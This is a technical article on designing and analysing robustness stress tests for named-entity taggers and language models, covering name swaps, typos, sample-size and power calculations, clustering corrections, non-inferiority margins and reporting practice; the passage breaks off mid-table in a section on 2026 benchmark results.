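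The labels for the sentences with regional names are also less certain than the rest. Majority agreement among annotators was 0.59 for these sentences, the lowest of the eight combinations of edit and task that the paper lists. It was 0.67 for swapped entities in NER and 0.84 for negation in sentiment analysis. A different group, the corpus's own annotators, labelled the original sentences, so differences in labelling habits could also change a model's score.

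GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, both reasoning models, scored as less stable on this task than GPT-4o and Llama, but they ran at temperature 1 and the other two at temperature 0. U does not separate chance differences between two answers from sensitivity to the edit. DeepSeek R1 scored at least 8.2 on every kind of edit, including some that hardly affected other models, which suggests a constant level of random variation. Running each model twice on the unedited sentences would measure this variation.

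Changing capitalisation barely affected BERT, and this also has a likely technical cause. The paper lists a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals, but its U for this edit was 0.9 on NER and exactly zero on two other tasks. One would expect such values from the other common version, which converts all text to lower case before processing it. If the paper used that version, BERT passed because the conversion removed the edit.

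### When the edit is at fault

Some apparent failures are reasonable responses to a bad edit. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, "China" becomes "Danish Realm" in a sentence that begins "I think , in comparison to". The tagger marked only "Danish", as a nationality. This was a mistake, but a fluent writer would have written "the Danish Realm".

A swap can also change the correct label without anyone noticing. Srinivasan and Vajjala replaced "Syria" with "Hyderabad" in "It was the second costly blunder by Syria in four minutes". They count the tagger's organisation label for "Hyderabad" as an error because "Syria" was a place. But "Hyderabad" in this sentence most naturally means a sports club, so the organisation label is defensible. In another sentence they replaced "Nicol", a player praising his opponent, with "Major". The tagger missed the name, but a reader who sees only that sentence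 might also take "Major" for a military rank.

Lower-casing can remove evidence that people need too. When "Iraq blames US" becomes "iraq blames us", nobody could tell from the new sentence alone that the last word meant a country, so counting a missed label there as a tagger's error would be unfair. Sentences like "ekeus plans talks in baghdad" are a fairer test, because the other words still show that one name is a person and the other a place.

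Automatic word replacement is especially risky for part-of-speech tagging. Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, edited NER test data in 13 lower-resource languages, such as Welsh and Sicilian, by replacing words near a name with the words whose internal representations in a language model were most similar. In their English examples, one model produced "males" for "hijackers" and "defeating" for "defeated", and another produced "parted" for "population". NER labels stay correct after such replacements, even if the sentence no longer makes sense. But "population" is a noun and "parted" is a verb, so keeping the original part-of-speech label would make the reference wrong.

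Typos added to test sentences need to resemble the ones people make. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that language models respond differently to human-like typos and to simple random ones. A tagger's score on randomly scrambled letters is therefore a poor guide to how well it will tag hastily typed messages.

Tokenisation can make a tagger look much worse than it is. If an edit merges two tokens and the scoring program still compares labels by their order, every later label shifts by one place. A tagger could then label all the later words correctly and still get almost no credit for them. Lin and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by making spaCy and Stanza use the corpus's own tokens. A simple check is to score the correct labels for the edited text as if they were a tagger's output. A score below 100% means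 the alignment is faulty.

Prompted language models raise another form of the problem because they may correct a typo when listing names, for example by writing "Baghdad" where the text has "Bahgdad". An exact string comparison would count this as one missed name and one false one, although the model recognised the place. The tester can ask for positions in the text, but Zhan and colleagues found that models are bad at giving them. Asking the model to copy the sentence with brackets around the names is a better option, provided the scoring program accepts corrected spelling.

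Even valid edits are hard to compare between studies, because each team programs its own. *perturber* (2026) provides 68 standard text edits in 11 families, so that two teams applying the same edit change the text in the same way. Researchers testing taggers would also have to agree on how to transfer the labels to the edited text.

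## Building a stress test step by step

Most of the name swaps described so far changed two things at once: they put a different name into a sentence, and the new name was usually less familiar to the tagger than the old one. A test that separates these effects makes a good worked example. Its question is whether an NER tagger finds people whose names were absent from its training data. The steps are:

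1. State the suspected failure and the result that would refute it.
2. Define the kind of sentence the result should apply to.
3. Draw source sentences from documents that nobody used to train the tagger.
4. Make two versions of each sentence, one with a name from the training data and one with a new name of the same kind.
5. Have two people label a sample without knowing which names are new.
6. Run a pilot, then fix the number of sentences.
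7. Freeze the test and keep part of it private.
8. Train the tagger with several seeds and run every copy on the same items.

### The failure and what would refute it

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned an encoder on CoNLL-2003 and suspects that it relies on remembered names. If it does, its recall should be lower for people whose names do not appear in the training data. The developer also has to decide how large a gap in recall would matter in practice, say six percentage points.

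A non-significant result would not refute the suspicion, because the test might be too small. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is more informative. If the whole interval is above zero, the tagger does worse on new names. If the whole interval is below six points, the developer can rule out a gap that matters. An interval that contains both zero and six leaves the question open. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes a similar approach, with equivalence tests adapted from an earlier method that fixed its bounds in advance.

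The test also has to measure the suspected cause, not just something correlated with it. Mathews suspected that unfamiliar names were the cause but grouped names by region, not by whether they occurred in the training data, so the regional differences are weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity.

### What counts as an unseen name

*TMR* (2021), the paper that introduced "tough mentions" recall, sorts test names into three groups. A name is seen if the training data contains the same words with the same type. It has an unseen type if the words occur there as a name, but only of another type, like "Newcastle" the football club when the training data has only the city. It has unseen tokens if that sequence of words never occurs there as a name.

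By this definition, "John Brown" can count as unseen even if the training data contains dozens of Johns and Browns. The example therefore needs a stricter rule, under which no word of an unseen name may occur anywhere in the labelled training data, in upper or lower case. This rule also excludes most names that are ordinary words, such as "Hope", which cause errors for a different reason.

The rule covers only the labelled data, not the pretraining data. *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition* (2023) used music recommendation queries in which the training and test sets shared at most 15% of their entities, but up to half of the corpus's entities had appeared in BERT's pretraining data. Using invented names, or names newer than the pretraining data, would avoid this overlap.

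### Choosing the source sentences

The developer might choose sentences from English news-agency articles that mention exactly one person, once, by first name and surname. The articles should be newer than the pretraining data, so the encoder cannot have learned the sentences themselves. Taking one random sentence from each of many random articles avoids clustering by article.

In some sentences, the name cannot be swapped because the rest of the sentence fits only one person, such as the winner of a particular election. The developer should write the rules for excluding these sentences beforehand and should not select sentences based on the tagger's errors. The developer should also report how many sentences the rules remove, since the result applies only to the kind of sentence that remains.

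Restricting the test to single mentions keeps the editing simple. For longer texts, *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) describes a system that replaces personal details and uses one replacement name for all mentions of a person. The system works from right to left, so a change in length does not shift the positions of names not yet replaced.

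### Making matched versions

Suppose that "Rolf Ekeus" is in the training data and "Nils Ahlin" is not. One source sentence then gives three versions:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Officials said Erik Holm would chair the inquiry . |
| Seen name | Officials said Rolf Ekeus would chair the inquiry . |
| Unseen name | Officials said Nils Ahlin would chair the inquiry . |

The recall on each version splits the total loss into two parts:

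original − unseen = (original − seen) + (seen − unseen)

The first difference on the right is the effect of swapping in a different name, and the second is the effect of that name being unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues had no version with a replacement name seen in training, so their drops combine both effects.

Swapping names can even raise a tagger's score. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with the same name, and repeated this for 20 names typical of each country. A BERT tagger found 98.1% of the original names (counted by token), 99.7% when the replacements were common American names, and 84.2% when they were Vietnamese. The loss on Vietnamese names is 13.9 points compared with the original text, but 15.5 compared with the American names.

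The seen and unseen names need to match in other respects, because those American and Vietnamese names differ in more than familiarity. In the example, both are Swedish men's names with two words, ten characters and ordinary capitals. Origin matters even among names that are all probably rare in the training data. BERT found only 90.6% of Ethiopian names, while an older LSTM tagger found 98.6%. Scores varied even more between individual names. Another LSTM's F1 was 98.8 when every person was called "Jose Mari Andrada" and 37.8 when every person was called "Trinity Washington", which combines an ordinary word and a place name.

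The form of the name matters too. *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (2020) found that pretrained taggers handled unseen names fairly well when names of that type followed a regular pattern. When the researchers removed the pattern but kept the same overlap between training and test names, performance fell by more than 40% for most entity types. If the unseen names in a stress test are more unusual in form than the seen ones, the results will partly reflect their form rather than whether the tagger saw them in training.

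Matching cannot remove every difference. People named in 1996 news stories were often famous, so seen names probably occur more often in the pretraining data as well. A developer who can retrain the tagger has a stronger control:

1. Divide a list of new names at random into lists A and B.
2. Swap the names from list A into the training data of one tagger, and those from list B into the training data of another.
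3. Test both taggers on both lists.

Each name then appears in the training data of only one of the two taggers, so differences in fame, length and origin cancel out. This requires a second round of training.

Like Mathews's templates, these items measure only recall, so the developer also needs a companion set with unfamiliar names of companies and places.

### Having people check a blind sample

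Two people should independently label a random sample of the edited sentences. Each sees only one version of any sentence and does not know which names are in the training data. They mark every name and its type, and can answer "not sure". The developer then reports how often they agreed on both the boundaries and the type, separately for seen and unseen versions.

The separate figures matter because the gap largely cancels out errors that affect both versions equally, but not errors confined to the unseen versions. *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition* found that people also scored lower on unseen names, possibly because the queries gave them too little context. If the labellers here can't tell that "Nils Ahlin" is a person, the tagger's failure to do so is not evidence of memorisation. If either version of a pair fails the check, both must be removed so that the remaining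 names still match.

If the labellers check one version from each of 119 source sentences and find no faults, the true share of faulty items could still be as high as about 2.5%, by the 3/n rule. That is acceptable when the gap of interest is six points, but not when it is one or two.

A fuller check is affordable. Otmakhova and colleagues paid €7,233 for two rounds of checks on four language tasks, or about €1 for each of the 6,800 items they kept. They inserted questions with known answers and discarded the work of annotators who failed them.

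### The pilot and the number of pairs

For each pair of sentences, the tagger can find the person in both versions, in neither, only with the seen name, or only with the unseen name. The first two outcomes do not affect the gap. Suppose the tagger is right only with the seen name in 8% of pairs and only with the unseen name in 2%. The share of pairs with different results, d, is then 0.10, and the gap, g, is 0.06. If the tagger is right on both versions in another 85% of pairs, its recall is 93% on seen names and 87% on unseen ones.

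The number of independent pairs needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

The first term in the brackets sets the bar for significance and uses the variance that would apply if there were no gap. The second adds the margin needed to clear that bar 80% of the time, using the variance when the gap is real. With the figures above,

n = (1.96 × 0.316 + 0.84 × 0.310)² / 0.0036 ≈ 216

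Medical researchers use the same kind of formula to compare two screening tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. The same 216 pairs would also give about an 80% chance of ruling out a six-point gap if there were no true gap and 10% of pairs still disagreed.

Other formulas give slightly different answers. Miller's gives 211 pairs and one by Miettinen gives 193. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* compares several such methods and advises taking the larger figure because none is clearly the right one. That paper prefers an exact version of McNemar's test for significance, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the standard exact version had considerably less power than the ordinary test. A variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability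 of the observed result, needed at most about three more pairs than the ordinary test. Mid-p is probably the better choice for a stress test of this size.

Card and colleagues suggest estimating d from development data or a pilot. *The paired A–Not A design* recommends a first look after about 30 participants, to estimate the rate of disagreement and the clustering. It advises against testing the hypothesis at that stage, so that early results do not influence the decision to continue. Here the equivalent would be 30 source sentences. The size of the gap is the smallest difference the developer cares about, so it should not come from the pilot.

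A pilot of 30 sentences gives only a rough value for d, so it is sensible to plan for a higher one. With d at 15% and a gap of six points, the test would need 325 independent pairs. Detecting a gap of three points with d at 10% takes 870 pairs, about four times as many as a six-point gap needs at the same d.

The pilot can also show whether the test works. Comparing two sets of seen names should give a gap near zero. Another check is to run a program known to have the fault, such as the 2003 competition's baseline, which marks only names it has stored from the training data. It should find nearly all the seen names and none of the unseen ones. If it does not, the name lists or the scoring contain a mistake.

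### Several pairs from one sentence

The figure of 216 assumes independent pairs, each from its own source sentence. To save work, the developer might put ten pairs of names into each sentence, but the results would then be correlated. In "Officials said ___ would chair the inquiry", the context makes it obvious that the gap holds a person, so the tagger might succeed with nearly every name. In a sentence with fewer clues, it might fail with most of the unseen names.

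If each source sentence supplies ten pairs and the correlation between the seen-minus-unseen differences within a sentence is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The test then needs 216 × 5.5 = 1,188 pairs, which rounds up to 1,190 pairs from 119 source sentences. The table shows the requirement for other numbers of pairs per sentence.

| Pairs per sentence | Design effect | Source sentences | Total pairs |
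|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 216 | 216 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 162 | 324 |
| 5 | 3 | 130 | 650 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 119 | 1,190 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 110 | 11,000 |

Using two pairs per sentence instead of one reduces the number of sentences required by 54, while going from ten pairs to a hundred reduces it by only nine. The number required never falls below 108, however many names are used.

The best number of pairs per source sentence depends on costs. If a new source sentence costs a, an additional pair costs b and the correlation is ρ, the cheapest number is √((1 − ρ)a / (ρb)). At a correlation of 0.5 this is √(a/b), so ten pairs per sentence is cheapest only if a sentence costs a hundred times as much as a pair. That may be true when a program makes the swaps and people check only a sample. If people check every pair, two or three per sentence will usually be better.

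The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and an estimate from the pilot should replace it. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) shows how much this correlation can vary. The study ran language models 13 times on each of 36 programming tasks and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, which correspond to correlations from about 0.12 to 0.95. Its original power calculation had treated the repeated runs as independent, so the planned power no longer applied. According to the paper, only more tasks, not more repetitions, would have raised the power.

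The power function in *evalci* has a parameter called ρ, which describes how often two models succeed or fail on the same items. It does not describe the correlation within a sentence, so setting it to 0.5 would not account for the clustering.

Names can form clusters too. If "Nils Ahlin" appears in 30 sentences and the tagger tends to mislabel that name, the 30 failures provide little more evidence than one would. Using each name only once is best, but the training data may not contain 1,190 suitable seen names. If it doesn't, the developer has to repeat some and allow for clustering by name as well as by sentence.

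### Why templates run out of information

The same arithmetic applies to templates. If k templates produce m pairs each, the equivalent number of independent pairs is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

As m grows, this approaches k/ρ but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, 28 templates are worth at most 56 independent pairs. A thousand pairs made from them would be worth about 54, and ten thousand about 56. Both are only about a quarter of the 216 the example needs.

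A test with few templates can still show a large effect, provided that the analysis treats each template as one observation. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested language models used as judges on 3,822 items built from only 42 questions. For each question, it counted how often typing errors and similar noise created an apparent bias and how often they removed one. For one Llama model, noise created bias more often than it removed it in 41 questions and tied in the other, which is very strong evidence of an effect. For Gemma, noise created bias more often in 14 questions and removed it more often in 6, with 22 ties, which is not significant. Treating all 3,822 items as separate observations would have made both results look more certain than they were.

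The choice of templates can also change the result. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) found that small rewordings that kept a similar meaning changed the measured bias considerably in four language tasks. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), one group of templates detected bias in a BERT model and another detected none. Adding names or other fillers to either group would not have revealed this disagreement.

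A developer who has to use templates can at least check whether a few of them determine the result. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) removed one template at a time and recomputed the effect, then resampled whole templates to get confidence intervals. These checks show how much the result depends on the existing templates, but not what would happen with new ones.

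### Using a language model to write items

A language model can write whole sentences or just suggest names to put into the real source sentences. For this example, using it only for names is safer. Generated sentences are not a sample of news text, so they can't show how often a tagger fails on news. A model asked for a sentence about a person may also tend to write one in which the context makes it obvious that the name is a person's, and a thousand sentences from one prompt may resemble each other like sentences from a template.

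Even then, many suggestions will be unsuitable. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) compared ways of replacing names and other personal details in 140 contexts from 35 languages. Reviewers accepted 97 replacements drawn at random from real values of the same language and type, so about three in ten did not fit. They accepted 107 when the choice also took account of the sentence, but only 58 to 63 when small character-based models trained for the purpose wrote the replacements. Larger general-purpose models probably do better, but these results are a good reason to start from lists of real names.

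Small language models also tend to repeat the examples in the prompt, a fault that *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting* mentions in its title, so ten requests may return the same few names. Otmakhova and colleagues encouraged variety by adding a region, chosen at random from a list, to the prompt for each edit. Annotators accepted 82% of the resulting swaps of names and cultural items as correct and fluent, leaving nearly one in five to discard.

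For the unseen-name test, the checks would be:

- A program searches the training data for every word of each suggested name, since a model asked for rare names cannot know which ones the tagger has seen.
- The program makes the swap itself and confirms that the rest of the sentence is unchanged.
- The program removes duplicate names, including any copied from the prompt.
- People judge whether the name fits the sentence, and label a blind sample as before.

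Testing a model on items it wrote also risks circularity. Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o for both roles and found no significant correlation between how well it produced each kind of edit and how stable it was when tested on that kind. This is reassuring but indirect, because GPT-4o could still do better on its own sentences than on another model's. A direct check would have two models write items, test both models on both sets, and see whether each does relatively better on its own. Until someone has done that for a given test, a model other than the one being tested should write the items.

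### Freezing the test and holding part of it back

Once the checks are complete, the developer freezes the sentences, both lists of names, the scoring program, the exclusion rules and the statistical test, since changing any of them could affect the result. Publishing a checksum, a short code computed from the files, lets others confirm later that the files haven't changed. If someone then finds a faulty item, the developer removes both versions of it, gives the test a new version number and rescores every tagger.

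The plan has to name a statistical test that allows for clustering, since McNemar's does not. One option is an adjusted version by Durkalski and colleagues, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses to compare patients' answers with those of their relatives. For each source sentence, let u be the number of pairs right only with the seen name, minus the number right only with the unseen name, divided by the number of pairs. The test statistic is

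χ² = (Σu)² / Σu²

where the sums run over source sentences. As in the ordinary test, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Ten pairs that all fail in one sentence now count as one large difference and not as ten separate ones.

Publication is a particular problem for this test because the names are no longer unseen once a developer trains on the published items. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) illustrates this risk using FLORES, a public test set for translation. Replacing one name in each sentence lowered the language model Bloomz's score by 5 to 10 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Replacing every name lowered it by 10 to 20 points. The researchers regard such drops as a possible sign of memorised test sentences, although some of the new names may also have been harder to translate.

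Correcting the labels of an old test set only partly protects against memorisation. Zhan and colleagues preferred CleanCoNLL for their memorisation tests because its corrected form is unlikely to have been in pretraining data. But the corrections changed the labels, and the Reuters stories themselves had been public for decades.

The developer can therefore keep a random part of the test private, dividing it so that no source sentence or name occurs in both parts. The private part needs 119 sentences to detect a six-point gap by itself, which brings the total to 238. If the gap later shrinks on the public part but not on the private one, developers have probably fitted the public items. With two sets of this size, the comparison can reliably detect only a difference of about 8.5 points or more between the gaps. The private items stay private only if the developer controls the tagger, because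 sending them to a company's hosted model gives the company a copy.

### How many seeds to train

The calculation so far applies to one trained copy of the tagger. A claim about the design or the training data needs several copies trained with different seeds, because the performance gap between seen and unseen names can vary with the seed.

Miller advises sampling repeated answers from a language model until they contribute little variance compared with the test items, and the same reasoning applies to seeds. With 119 source sentences, the standard error of the gap from the choice of sentences is about 2.1 points. If the gap also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard error is 2.9 points with one seed, 2.3 with five and 2.2 with ten. Five seeds are therefore a reasonable minimum, since another five reduce the error by only about 0.1 points. If the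 standard deviation across the first five seeds is much larger than 2 points, ten or more would be worthwhile.

Even with five seeds, this variation would lower the test's power from 80% to about 73% for detecting a six-point gap. Using about 144 source sentences instead of 119 would bring it back to 80%. Training more copies could not quite do this, because some variation between seeds always remains.

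Every copy should label the same frozen items. If each seed had its own random set of sentences, the measured gaps of two copies would typically differ by about three points even if the copies were identical, and the developer could not tell this from a real effect of the seed. Shared items also let the developer separate sentences that every copy gets wrong from those that only one or two do. When the developer compares two designs on the same items, the difficulty of the sentences largely cancels out. The developer should average over the copies for each pair before computing the standard error, because the 5,950 results from testing five copies on 1,190 pairs are not independent.

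A prompted language model has no training seed for the user to change, so the user samples several answers to each question instead of retraining the model. In Miller's example, with questions spread evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the answers, because this can change the model's average score and increase the differences between questions. The stress test should use the temperature the tagger will use in practice.

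## Reporting results and drawing conclusions about reliability

Suppose that the developer also tests the tagger on typos. A program takes 216 sentences, each from a different article and containing one person's name, and swaps two neighbouring letters in one word outside the name. The tagger finds 201 of the names in the original sentences and 199 in the edited ones. This drop is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the tagger is robust to typos.

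### What a reader needs in order to check the result

| Item to report | In the typo test |
|---|---|
| Scores before and after editing, on the same sentences | 201 and 199 names found, out of 216 |
| Changes in each direction | 6 names found only before the edit ("broken"), 4 found only after it ("repaired") |
| Paired difference, with its interval | A drop of 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 3.8 |
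| Number of pairs and of source sentences | 216 of each |
| Exact definition of the edit | Which words and letters the program may swap, its version and its random seed |
| Every type of edit tried | Results for all of them, including those that had no effect |
| Correction for multiple tests | The method, and the number of tests it covers |
| Training seeds | The same counts for each trained copy |
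| Examples of errors | All ten sentences where the result changed |
| Output for every sentence | A file with the scoring program |

Total accuracy alone is not enough because broken and repaired items cancel out. *perturber* reports that swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" hardly moved the average accuracy of the language models tested, although about fifty answers changed on each model. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons between language models and versions compressed to cut running costs. The typical share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

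For the main results, Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and clusters, putting each standard error in brackets under its score, and adding a separate table of paired differences with their intervals. In a stress test, the clusters are the source sentences.

The number of edits tried matters because some will appear to do harm by chance. If a developer tests 17 harmless edits at the 5% level and the results are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.29% for each edit. Holm's method controls the same risk and detects at least as many real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 17, the next with 5% divided by 16, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. No correction can help if the report leaves out the edits that had no effect, because readers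 then cannot tell how many tests were run.

A developer who uses a prompted model has more to record. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, recommends documenting each revision of the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The record should also include the scoring rules. In a small experiment, Singh changed only the program that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and the measured accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

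If only ten results change, the developer can print every sentence, but if hundreds do, a random sample is better than a selection of striking ones. Reading the sentences can also expose faults in the edit, such as a letter swap that turns "form" into "from", a real word with a different part of speech.

### Why a non-significant drop is weak evidence

McNemar's statistic for six broken and four repaired names is (6 − 4)²/10, or 0.4, far below the 3.84 needed for significance. To see what else the data allow, the developer needs the interval. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* gives the variance of a paired difference, and its square root is the standard error:

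SE = √((d − g²) / n)

Here d is the share of pairs whose result changed (10/216, or 4.6%), g is the drop (2/216, or 0.9 points) and n is 216. The standard error is 1.46 points, giving an interval from −1.9 to 3.8. Typos may therefore have helped slightly or reduced the share of names found by almost four points. The tagger missed 6.9% of names in the original sentences, so a drop of 3.8 points would increase the misses by more than half.

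The test was too small to rule this out. With the same share of changed results, a true drop of two points would reach significance only about 28% of the time. A smaller test makes a finding of "no significant drop" even more likely. If a developer tests 20 pairs and finds three broken names and none repaired, the drop is 15 points, but McNemar's statistic is 3, which is not significant.

Medical researchers have often mistaken a non-significant difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim was based on a non-significant test for a difference.

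The simple interval is also a little too narrow here, because only ten pairs changed. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* reports that some statisticians are dissatisfied with it and cites a simulation study in which an interval by Tango was among the best. Tango's interval contains the true drops that are compatible with the counts, much as the Wilson interval does for a single accuracy. For the typo test, it runs from −2.3 to 4.3.

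### Setting a margin for robustness

To claim robustness, the developer needs a maximum acceptable drop, like the six-point limit in the unseen-name test. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority margin. As Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, medical researchers fix the margin before the trial and call the new treatment non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of it. For a stress test, the upper end of the confidence interval for the drop must be below the margin.

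The typo test supports the claim with a margin of six points but is inconclusive with a margin of two. With a margin of four points, it would pass using the simple interval and fail using Tango's, so the developer has to choose both the margin and the type of interval in advance. If typos really cause no drop and the share of changed results stays at 4.6%, the test would need about 900 pairs to have an 80% chance of meeting a two-point margin.

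Justifying the margin is the hard part. Axelsson suggests, among other things, that researchers who regard a gain of a given size as noteworthy should not dismiss a loss of the same size as trivial. NER researchers have published gains of less than one F1 point as progress for two decades, so a four-point margin needs a reason specific to the application. For example, a person might check the output and be able to cope with four more missed names in every hundred.

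Developers of compressed language models have mostly skipped this step. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none came with a margin stated in advance. None came with item-level outputs for the relevant tasks either, so readers could not run the test themselves. The audit does not show that the claims are false.

Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a null result about language models. For the typo test, this margin is 3.3 points at a one-sided 5% level. Readers can then compare it with their own margin. But a developer who has seen the figure can always call 3.3 points negligible, so this option works best alongside a margin fixed beforehand.

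A drop can be statistically significant and still acceptable. If 5,000 independent pairs produced 150 broken and 100 repaired names, the interval for the drop would run from 0.4 to 1.6 points. Typos would clearly do some harm, but the drop would stay within a two-point margin.

Careless work tends to hide real differences, so it can make a tagger look more robust than it is. Axelsson warns that a trial can show two treatments to be equivalent because they were delivered badly and neither had its proper effect. Similarly, a tagger's score can stay the same because the edit never reached it. For example, one version of BERT converts all text to lower case before reading it, which removes any change in capitalisation. The developer can guard against this by comparing the tagger's actual input before and after the edit, and by including a much more severe edit that is certain to lower the score.

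Small acceptable losses can also add up. If each new version of a tagger only has to score within two points of the previous one, the score could fall ten points over five updates without any version failing the test. Comparing every version with the first one avoids this.

A claim that a tagger is robust to a whole list of edits requires it to meet the margin on every one. This claim needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure defeats it, but it does need larger test sets. With 17 independent edits and an 80% chance of passing each, even a tagger that no edit harms would pass them all only about 2% of the time. Claiming robustness only to the edits the tagger happened to pass does require a correction.

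### Estimating the error rate in use

A stress test deliberately contains far more difficult cases than ordinary text, so its error rate is not the rate that users will experience. As with the hard and easy cases in a challenge set, the developer can weight the results, here by how often each kind of case occurs in use:

overall error = w × e₁ + (1 − w) × e₂

Suppose that the tagger misses 20% of unseen names and 5% of the others, and that unseen names make up 30% of the mentions in a user's text. The overall error is

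0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

If 60% of the names in a user's text were unseen, the same tagger would miss 14% of names. The stress test provides the 20% miss rate on unseen names, but the 30% share of unseen names has to come from the text the tagger will process. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of a 2026 publication by the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Neither matches accuracy in use if the mix of cases is different.

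All three inputs are estimates. If the error rates come from 300 unseen names and 1,000 others, and the 30% comes from 200 mentions, then

SE² = w² × SE(e₁)² + (1 − w)² × SE(e₂)² + (e₁ − e₂)² × SE(w)²

which gives a standard error of just under one point if the cases are independent. The estimate is therefore 9.5% with a margin of about 1.9 points either way. Labelling more unseen names would reduce it most, because the first term is the largest.

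People have to find the 200 mentions by reading the text. If the developer counts only names that the tagger marks, unseen names will be under-represented because the tagger misses more of them. In this example, unseen names would make up 26.5% of the names found, and the estimated error would fall to 9.0%.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 unseen names resemble those in the user's text. It does not work with a challenge set of sentences that other taggers got wrong, because that selection inflates the error rate. It also assumes that the groups do not overlap, since a misspelt unseen name would otherwise count under both typos and unseen names. Such names may also have a higher error rate than either group.

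Weighting each drop by how often the edit occurs in use keeps rare problems in proportion. If 4% of sentences contain a typo like those in the test, a drop of 3.8 points on those sentences raises the overall error by only 0.15 points. An edit that never occurs in use has a weight of zero. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), a robustness test for programs that turn text into numerical representations, found its largest drops when it changed the language of the text, but notes that these drops do not indicate a lack of robustness for someone who will use the program only in English.

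The report needs separate error rates for new and familiar names as well as the average, because the average can hide which people the errors affect. A person whose name is new to the tagger has a 20% chance of being missed each time, whatever the overall rate is.

### Training on the stress test

Once a developer finds a weakness, an obvious remedy is to train the tagger on some of the stress-test items. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) used such training to investigate why models fail. They trained an existing model further on a small part of a challenge set, then tested it on the rest of that set and on the original test set.

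The models predate BERT and were not taggers. Five of the six challenge sets tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, added distracting sentences to a reading-comprehension test. The results fell into three patterns.

| Gap between original and challenge scores | Original score | Suggested explanation | Challenge sets |
|---|---|---|---|
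| Closes | Holds | The training data lacked such examples | Irrelevant phrases that add shared words or a negation |
| Remains | Holds | This kind of model cannot learn to handle them | Spelling errors, sentences of very different lengths |
| Closes wholly or partly | Falls | The two sets conflict, or the challenge set has exploitable patterns | Numerical reasoning, Adversarial SQuAD |

One model needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap on the irrelevant phrases. A failure that so few examples can mostly fix probably reflects something missing from the training data. When the gap remains, the explanation is less certain, since more examples or a different training procedure might have helped.

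The numerical reasoning set shows why a closed gap can be misleading. One model closed the gap completely with 100 examples, but it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could get over 80% of the items right. For instance, 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same answer. The model had probably learned patterns like these, which would also explain why its original score fell. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for reasoning about tables, where further training on 100 to 300 edited examples improved scores on edited examples but lowered scores on the original test sets.

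A name test could go wrong in the same way. If every training sentence contains a person's name, the tagger can learn to mark any unfamiliar capitalised word as a person. Its recall on the remaining items would rise, and the new mistakes would appear only when it was tested on companies and places or on the original test set.

After such training, a better score on the remaining items shows only that the tagger can handle items built in the same way, not that the original weakness has gone. To show that, the developer needs to test the same weakness with different names, source sentences and methods of construction, and to check that the original score has not dropped.

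### Recent evidence from general language models

The following studies from 2026 tested general language models, not taggers, on mostly multiple-choice questions. They are useful mainly for what they show about measuring robustness.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited eight benchmarks in ways that leave the correct answers unchanged, and report that average performance fell by up to about 21%. The table gives the drops in percentage points for four of their eight main models, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the question.

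| Model | Typos and other word-level edits | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
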